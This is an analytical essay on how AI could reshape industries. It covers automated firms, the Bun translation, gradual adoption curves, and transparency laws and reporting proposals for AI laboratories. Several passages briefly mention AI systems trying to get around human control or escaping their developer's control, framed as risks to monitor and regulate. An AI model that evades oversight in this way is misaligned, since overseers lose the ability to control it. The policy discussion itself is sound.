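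Companies today cannot copy their managers. A restaurant chain can copy its menu and kitchens, but it has to hire and train a new manager for each branch. Patel cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks this is why the best companies have not taken over every market. An automated company could copy its AI managers and let a central AI learn from the experience of every copy.

Such a company could threaten others by entering their markets, perhaps ten at once, because it would not have to find ten management teams. It could also stop buying from them. Patel suggests it would have little reason to pay another firm's profit margin if its own copies could do the work. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because arranging every piece of work through the market is expensive. If coordination inside a company becomes much cheaper, companies should grow larger.

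Patel doubts that this would end with one company running the whole economy, because a company's internal plans can drift from what people want and it needs profits and losses to correct them. He also expects private data and intellectual property to become more valuable once skilled labour is easy to copy. General Motors, for instance, could create an AI engineer as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. He is only 25 per cent confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

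A shortage of chips would also protect other companies. Suppose an automated company could save $2 million by rebuilding its payroll program, but could earn $5 million by using the same chips to do research for customers. It should keep buying its payroll software, even though its AI could write a better version. This protection weakens as AI needs less computing power for each job.

Nobody has yet built a company like the one Patel describes. His argument is most useful for showing how much of the delay in the table above comes from scarce human labour. Copying could remove that part of the delay, but an insurance team would still have to wait for the regulator, however many copies of it there were.

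### Rebuilding software in eleven days

Software companies have long relied on their products being expensive to rebuild. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example of how far that cost has fallen. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 of its lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors.

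The translation took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Some wrote code, while others checked it for mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. The computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, AI made the job about 5 times cheaper and 33 times faster.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for translation. Claude had the complete original program to copy, and a test suite with more than a million checks that worked equally well for both versions. A competitor rebuilding Salesforce would have neither, and would have to work out what the software does from the outside, including thousands of rare cases that customers rely on and nobody has written down. Bun's tests also missed some errors, and Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced,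 all since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, so he has an interest in the result, but he describes the process in enough detail for others to check much of it.

The new version of Bun took longer to reach users than Claude took to write it. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, and Anthropic first included it in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool, on 17 June. That gap was three times as long as the translation itself, even though Anthropic owned both Bun and Claude Code and needed no customer's permission. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code in July, when Bun's latest standard release was still the one from before the translation.

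Cheaper rebuilding can also help the companies it threatens. An old software company often has a product that its engineers are afraid to change, but it also has the source code and tests that an outsider lacks. It could modernise its own program the way Sumner did. Companies protected only by the difficulty of writing the code would lose that protection, but those with the code and loyal customers might end up stronger.

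### More code, few more releases

One successful project can give a misleading picture of an industry. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved changes to their code 180 per cent more often, but they worked on 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for users.

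Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. If a stage receives A times as much input from the stage before, and people do no more work, its output rises by a factor of

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Even if A is infinite, G is only 1.59. The model has five such stages between lines of code and releases, and the limit gets tighter at each one. If AI helped only with writing code, an unlimited supply of code would therefore raise the number of releases by only about 9 per cent. Agents have already raised it by more than that because they do some of the later work, and the limit should loosen further as they do more of it.

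Customers' behaviour changed even less. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Either most of the extra apps were not very good or people never found them, but Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which.

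The study does not cover software that companies sell to other companies or programs they build for themselves, which were the main worry in early 2026. A company that replaces a supplier's software with its own program does not need an app store. The data also end around the time of the Bun translation, so they mostly describe weaker tools. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that cheap code alone does not take customers from established products.

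Bun fits this pattern because it already had tests, users and a way to distribute new versions, so writing the code was the slow part. A new competitor would have to build up all three before faster coding could earn it much revenue.

### The most and least exposed firms

The most exposed companies sell something that an AI model can produce almost entirely by itself, such as homework help, routine translation or simple stock images. Their customers can leave at any time. These companies often have no private data or licence to protect them, and the competing AI product may be free. Chegg's history suggests that such a company can lose almost half its market value in a day but take years to lose the same share of its revenue.

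Business software is harder to classify. Hargreaves Lansdown expects companies to do well if they have private data, deep knowledge of how their customers work, or regulations that make them hard to replace. It considers companies much more vulnerable if they mainly offer a pleasant interface or a task that an AI agent could soon do. In both groups, companies that charge per user face an extra risk when their customers employ fewer people.

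The least exposed companies sell something that a model cannot produce, or hold assets that take years to build. A hospital, a water company and a chip factory could use AI to cut their office costs, but a laboratory with the best model would not have their buildings, equipment or permits. Security companies may gain customers as attacks become easier, if they can defend against AI at least as well as a laboratory can. Low debt gives all of these companies more time to respond.

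A laboratory's closest competitors may be in more danger than any of these. Many customers of AI models pay for each use and can switch models by changing a few lines of code. Rival laboratories also depend on investors, who may leave as soon as they stop believing the laboratory can catch up. Suppose a laboratory has costs of $10 billion a year, revenue of $6 billion and $4 billion in cash, which would last a year. If customers representing 80 per cent of its revenue left at once and investors refused to provide more money, the cash would last about five and a half months. The laboratory could become obsolete within weeks, since it might be unable to win customers back at any price that covered its costs, but it would take longer to become insolvent.

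The leader would also need enough chips to serve the customers who wanted to switch. Suppose two laboratories each have half the market and use all their chips. The leader can serve all the rival's customers too only if it halves the computing power each request needs or gets more chips. Until then, it will probably raise its price or limit how much each customer can use, and some customers will have to stay with the weaker model.

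## How gradual adoption across an industry differs

Most technologies change an industry without any one firm racing ahead. Firms adopt them at different times and reorganise their work around them, a process called diffusion. Firms can still fail during this process, but they can usually see what their competitors are doing and buy the same tools.

### From one trial to a whole industry

An insurer might first have one claims team try an AI system for three months. If letters take up 10 per cent of the team's working day and the system halves the time spent on them, the team saves 5 per cent of its time.

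Next, engineers connect the system to the claims database, managers decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and the other teams learn to use it. The insurer now saves about 5 per cent across the whole department.

Larger gains from AI usually require a firm to reorganise. Suppose an insurance claim passes through four desks and waits two days at each. Using AI to write letters faster hardly shortens those eight days, but if AI lets one person handle the whole claim, the wait might fall to two. The insurer would have to merge departments and retrain people who each know a quarter of the process.

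Imitation then carries the change to other insurers. They notice that a competitor pays claims faster, hire away one of its managers, or buy from the same supplier. At first there are few adopters to copy, and near the end there are few firms left to persuade, so adoption is fastest in the middle. If s is the share of firms that have adopted, the simplest equation for this is:

ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s)

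The constant k sets the speed. The solution is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted it to American farmers' use of a more productive seed. Farmers in Iowa switched within a few years. Many in the South began much later, partly because seed companies first had to breed varieties that suited each region. Farmers also switched faster where the new seed was more profitable.

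### The curve applied to American firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share that said yes rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026.

On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption, s ÷ (1 − s), grow by the same percentage in each period. The odds rose from 0.220 to 0.282 in those eight months, so k is about 0.38 per year. The table continues the curve and compares it with a straight line that adds 6 percentage points a year.

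| Years after July 2026 | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 29% | 28% |
| 2 | 37% | 34% |
| 3.4 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 65% | 52% |
| 7 | 80% | 64% |
| 9.2 | 90% | 77% |

This calculation is not a forecast, because two survey results cannot show that adoption follows a logistic curve, and rounding alone makes a large difference. If the true shares were 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, half of firms would use AI after 2.6 years, but with 18.5 and 21.5 per cent it would take 4.6 years. The curve also assumes that every firm will adopt eventually. If only 60 per cent ever find a use for AI, reaching half would take 4.8 years and the share would never reach 90 per cent.

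Griliches's result suggests that a much more useful AI system would also speed up adoption by raising k, because more firms would find it worth the trouble. Doubling k would halve all the times in the table. But k would have had to be almost 60 times higher for adoption to reach half of American firms within three weeks of July 2026. With k unchanged, adoption rises by only about half a percentage point in three weeks, even at the curve's steepest point.

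### What adopters report

Firms can use AI without gaining much from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of about an hour and a half a week. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent.

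The gap between 70 and 22 per cent probably has more to do with how the surveys measure adoption than with differences between the countries. Most firms are very small, so a survey that gives every firm equal weight can show low adoption even when most people work at firms that use AI. Suppose ten large firms employ as many people as 90 small ones. If all the large firms and 12 of the small ones use AI, only 22 per cent of firms have adopted it, but they employ 57 per cent of the workers. The result also depends on whether a survey counts a firm as a user when one employee drafts an email with a chatbot.

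Large companies are adopting AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. On a logistic curve, that is a k of about 0.59, more than one and a half times the Census rate. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and does not survey a random sample, so the direction of change in its figures is more trustworthy than the levels.

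Neither survey describes companies about to put their competitors out of business. A productivity gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is smaller than the ordinary difference between a well-run firm and a badly run one. The surveys' figures are averages, however, and a few firms could be gaining far more than the rest.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to arrive over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies despite their far-reaching effects. By "normal", they mean that people and institutions can shape the technology as it spreads and shouldn't expect it to act outside their control.

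"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing new AI methods from building useful products and from adoption. Each stage has its own limits on speed. New methods can improve quickly, but developers have to turn them into reliable products, and then users' habits, procedures and laws have to change. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage, so a model can do well on a law exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

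The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and they would still need to find out how a more intelligent model behaves with real patients.

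They also doubt that superhuman AI would take over the remaining work. They think people already get much of their power from tools and organisations, which AI will strengthen. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI systems. If they are right, an existing company would have years to learn this, and a laboratory with a better model would be one supplier among several.

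Electricity is a historical example of gradual adoption. The economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) explains why it took so long to raise factory productivity. American cities had power stations from the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Owners therefore built tall, compact buildings and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Builders could then spread a factory over a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners had little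 reason to abandon a sound old building for this, so much of the change came only as new factories were built.

AI needs less construction than electricity did, and a software company can deliver a new model to every customer on the same day, so electrification is a poor guide to how many years AI adoption will take. It is better evidence about which part of adoption is slow, because electric motors were available long before factories were ready to use them.

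### Why the gains may be hard to see at first

A company reorganising around AI can look less productive than one ignoring it. New procedures and skills are a kind of investment, but accountants and statisticians mostly don't count them as one. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose an insurer's 100 claims staff settle 1,000 claims a week. For a year, ten of them redesign the department instead, and the other 90 settle 900 a week. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, which understates what the staff produce because the redesign is valuable too. The next year all 100 settle 1,200 claims a week, and measured productivity rises by a third. That overstates the gain because it leaves out the work that made the improvement possible. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected American data for this kind of investment in computers and software,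 productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

McKinsey's flat 37 per cent could therefore come from firms at the bottom of the J-curve or, equally, from firms that have spent money on AI for no benefit. Spending on training and redesign would not distinguish the two, because both kinds of firm would have done it. A better test is whether the firms that reorganised first start to outperform similar firms that did not.

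### A laboratory does not have to wait for its customers

Slow adoption across an industry does not limit how fast AI can improve inside a laboratory. The software loop that Eth and Davidson study can run without other industries changing how they work. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the basic research loop does not pass through the wider economy, which matters mainly as a source of money and data. They add that politics and regulation could greatly slow deployment even if research accelerated.

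Adoption inside a laboratory also avoids most of the delays in the insurance example, because the people who build the tool use it themselves and can fix it the same afternoon. At OpenAI, for example, agents went from working fewer hours than the researchers to working about three times as many within one summer.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, because their argument is mainly about effects on the world. The disagreement is over whether a laboratory can build broadly capable AI without information from its use. Reed's argument about missing data implies that it cannot. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* points to a similar view from Patel, who writes of the need for a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". On this view, diffusion is part of the take-off, and the firm with the most varied customers would learn the fastest. A firm could still become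 dominant this way, but it could not do so in secret, because its AI would have to be widely used.

Years of gradual adoption could also make a later breakthrough spread much faster. An insurer that has already connected an AI system to its database and retrained its staff can switch to a better model in days, while one that has never tried AI would have to start with a trial. A breakthrough in 2026 would come when most firms had done little of this work, but the same breakthrough ten years later might reach most firms almost at once. The same preparation would equip existing firms to use the new model themselves, if the laboratory agreed to sell it.

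### The two scenarios compared

The table compares gradual adoption with a take-off inside one firm. The take-off case assumes that the laboratory keeps its best model private at first.

| | Gradual adoption | Take-off inside one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability | Any firm that can pay for it | One laboratory |
| What limits its speed | Integration, reorganisation, contracts, regulation | Research returns, experiments, training time |
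| Who gains | Early adopters at first, then customers through lower prices | The laboratory, and later whoever it sells to |
| How rivals can respond | Buy the same tools, copy successful firms, hire their staff | Wait for a leak, repeat the research, or buy access if the laboratory allows it |
| How labour and law adjust | Workers retrain and lawmakers amend rules over years | Little changes before release, then everyone has to react at once |
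| What outsiders can see | Prices, product launches, adoption surveys | Possibly nothing beyond hints, unless the laboratory opens its records |

The fifth row would matter even if no company failed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that institutions already take years to understand a new technology, and that this may not speed up when AI research does. AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain. Lawmakers in a hurry might pass rules that are too broad or unenforceable, although visible acceleration could also push them to act sooner. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Christiano expects the economy to speed up first, which is reassuring here mainly because the earlier speed-up would provide that warning.

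### What outsiders can and cannot see

Gradual adoption leaves evidence in many places. An insurer that uses AI to cut its costs lowers its prices or reports higher profits. It advertises for different staff, and its suppliers announce their contracts with it. Each sign is weak, but thousands of firms produce them, so the Census Bureau can follow the trend without seeing inside any particular company.

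A take-off inside one laboratory might leave few such traces. The company's public model, prices and customer numbers could all stay the same for months. Outsiders might notice that it was buying more chips than its sales could explain, or hiring fewer researchers. But it could be buying the chips for a product launch, or hiring less because it is short of money. Satellite pictures and electricity use can reveal a data centre's size, but not whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring computing power, but these would face the same difficulty.

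Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would show more. One is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on chips and other equipment instead of people. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on computing power has a capital share of 67 per cent. If it later spends $9 billion on computing power with the same staff costs, the share rises to 90 per cent. Automation would raise the share, but so would a decision to run larger experiments.

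They therefore recommend reading several measures together. If the capital share rose while researchers spent less time writing code and more time checking AI's work, automation would be a more likely explanation than bigger experiments. Other measures cover how a laboratory divides its computing power, how often it lets AI take part in important research decisions, and how often its AI systems try to get around human control. A laboratory could also compare its progress on safety research with its progress on capability, a comparison that public benchmarks rarely allow.

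Publishing everything could help rivals, which is why Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some of the data confidentially, perhaps releasing only industry averages. But averages make it hard to spot a take-off confined to one firm. If one laboratory doubles its pace of research and four others do not change, the average rises by 20 per cent, the same as if all five had sped up by 20 per cent. A regulator would need the figures for each firm, even if the public saw only the average.

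### What laboratories must disclose

In late 2026, outsiders still depend mostly on what companies choose to tell them about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" and that the early transparency laws do not focus on this subject.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) comes closest. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries cover models that are not for sale, but they only address risk, so a laboratory could double its research speed without having to report it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers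 of the most powerful general models to assess serious risks and report incidents, but leaves much the same gap. In New York, developers have had to register since November 2026, and the rest of the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The federal government relies on promises from AI companies. In September, six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for each to hire an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for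 each to adopt minimum standards for internal controls. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The White House statement that CNA quotes contains no promise to report how much research AI does or how fast it is improving.

Anthropic has gone further on its own. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026), six METR researchers have had nearly the same access to new Claude models as employees since mid-October. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using that model's output to improve later models' capabilities. The company can withdraw either measure, and its competitors do not have to adopt them.

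### Proposals for reporting on the research loop

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Centre for the Governance of AI, September 2026) recommends that governments make this kind of reporting compulsory. Its lead author is the Centre's Alan Chan, and its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper also recommends that auditors work inside the leading companies. Each company would have to report how far it had automated its research, how fast its AI was improving, how it divided its research spending, and whether AI took part in important decisions.

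These reports would give outsiders most of what they need to notice a take-off confined to one firm or field. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a scenario from the paper in which a year's advances happen within weeks. According to the paper, an explosion is far from certain, but there would be little time to act once it began.

Ord proposes that laboratories report their generation times, which cannot be worked out from growth rates alone. Suppose two laboratories both double their efficiency every three months, one through a fourfold gain in each six-month cycle and the other through a 26 per cent gain in each monthly cycle. The second laboratory can use each discovery in further research five months sooner, and a regulator who wanted to inspect every new model would have to visit it six times as often.

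Generation times would also show whether laboratories were reporting often enough for the reports to be useful. Anthropic finished three unreleased models one to two months apart. If a laboratory completes a generation every 45 days, two new generations can appear between one quarterly report and the next. A laboratory with overlapping training runs could make its generation time look longer or shorter, so the rule would have to define when a cycle starts and ends.

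A required pause between generations would act on the same quantity. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law of this kind. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If cycles take 45 days and do not overlap, a laboratory completes about eight a year. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would cut that to about six, and a 90-day wait to fewer than three. The pause would not limit the gain from each cycle, which could still be larger than before.

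Another proposal, a Senate measure, is less specific about research. It would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that directly targets how companies use AI to develop new models.

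Anthropic's draft bill would require public reports on new models and regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it foresaw a disaster in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The disaster would also have to be caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government could not seek a halt just because a model made a competitor's product worthless.

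None of the three broader bills before Congress had become law by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use. A federal agency could also limit a company's capability growth. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which is enough time for 12 generations of AI models if each took 45 days.

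Even good reporting would mainly inform governments and auditors. An auditor who learned that a laboratory had a far better contract-checking model would normally have to keep it confidential, so a company selling contract-checking software to law firms would still find out on the day of the release. Warning that company in time would require public information, such as how many months a laboratory's best internal model is ahead of the one it sells. A laboratory could publish that number without revealing how it built either model, but its rivals would also learn how far behind they were.
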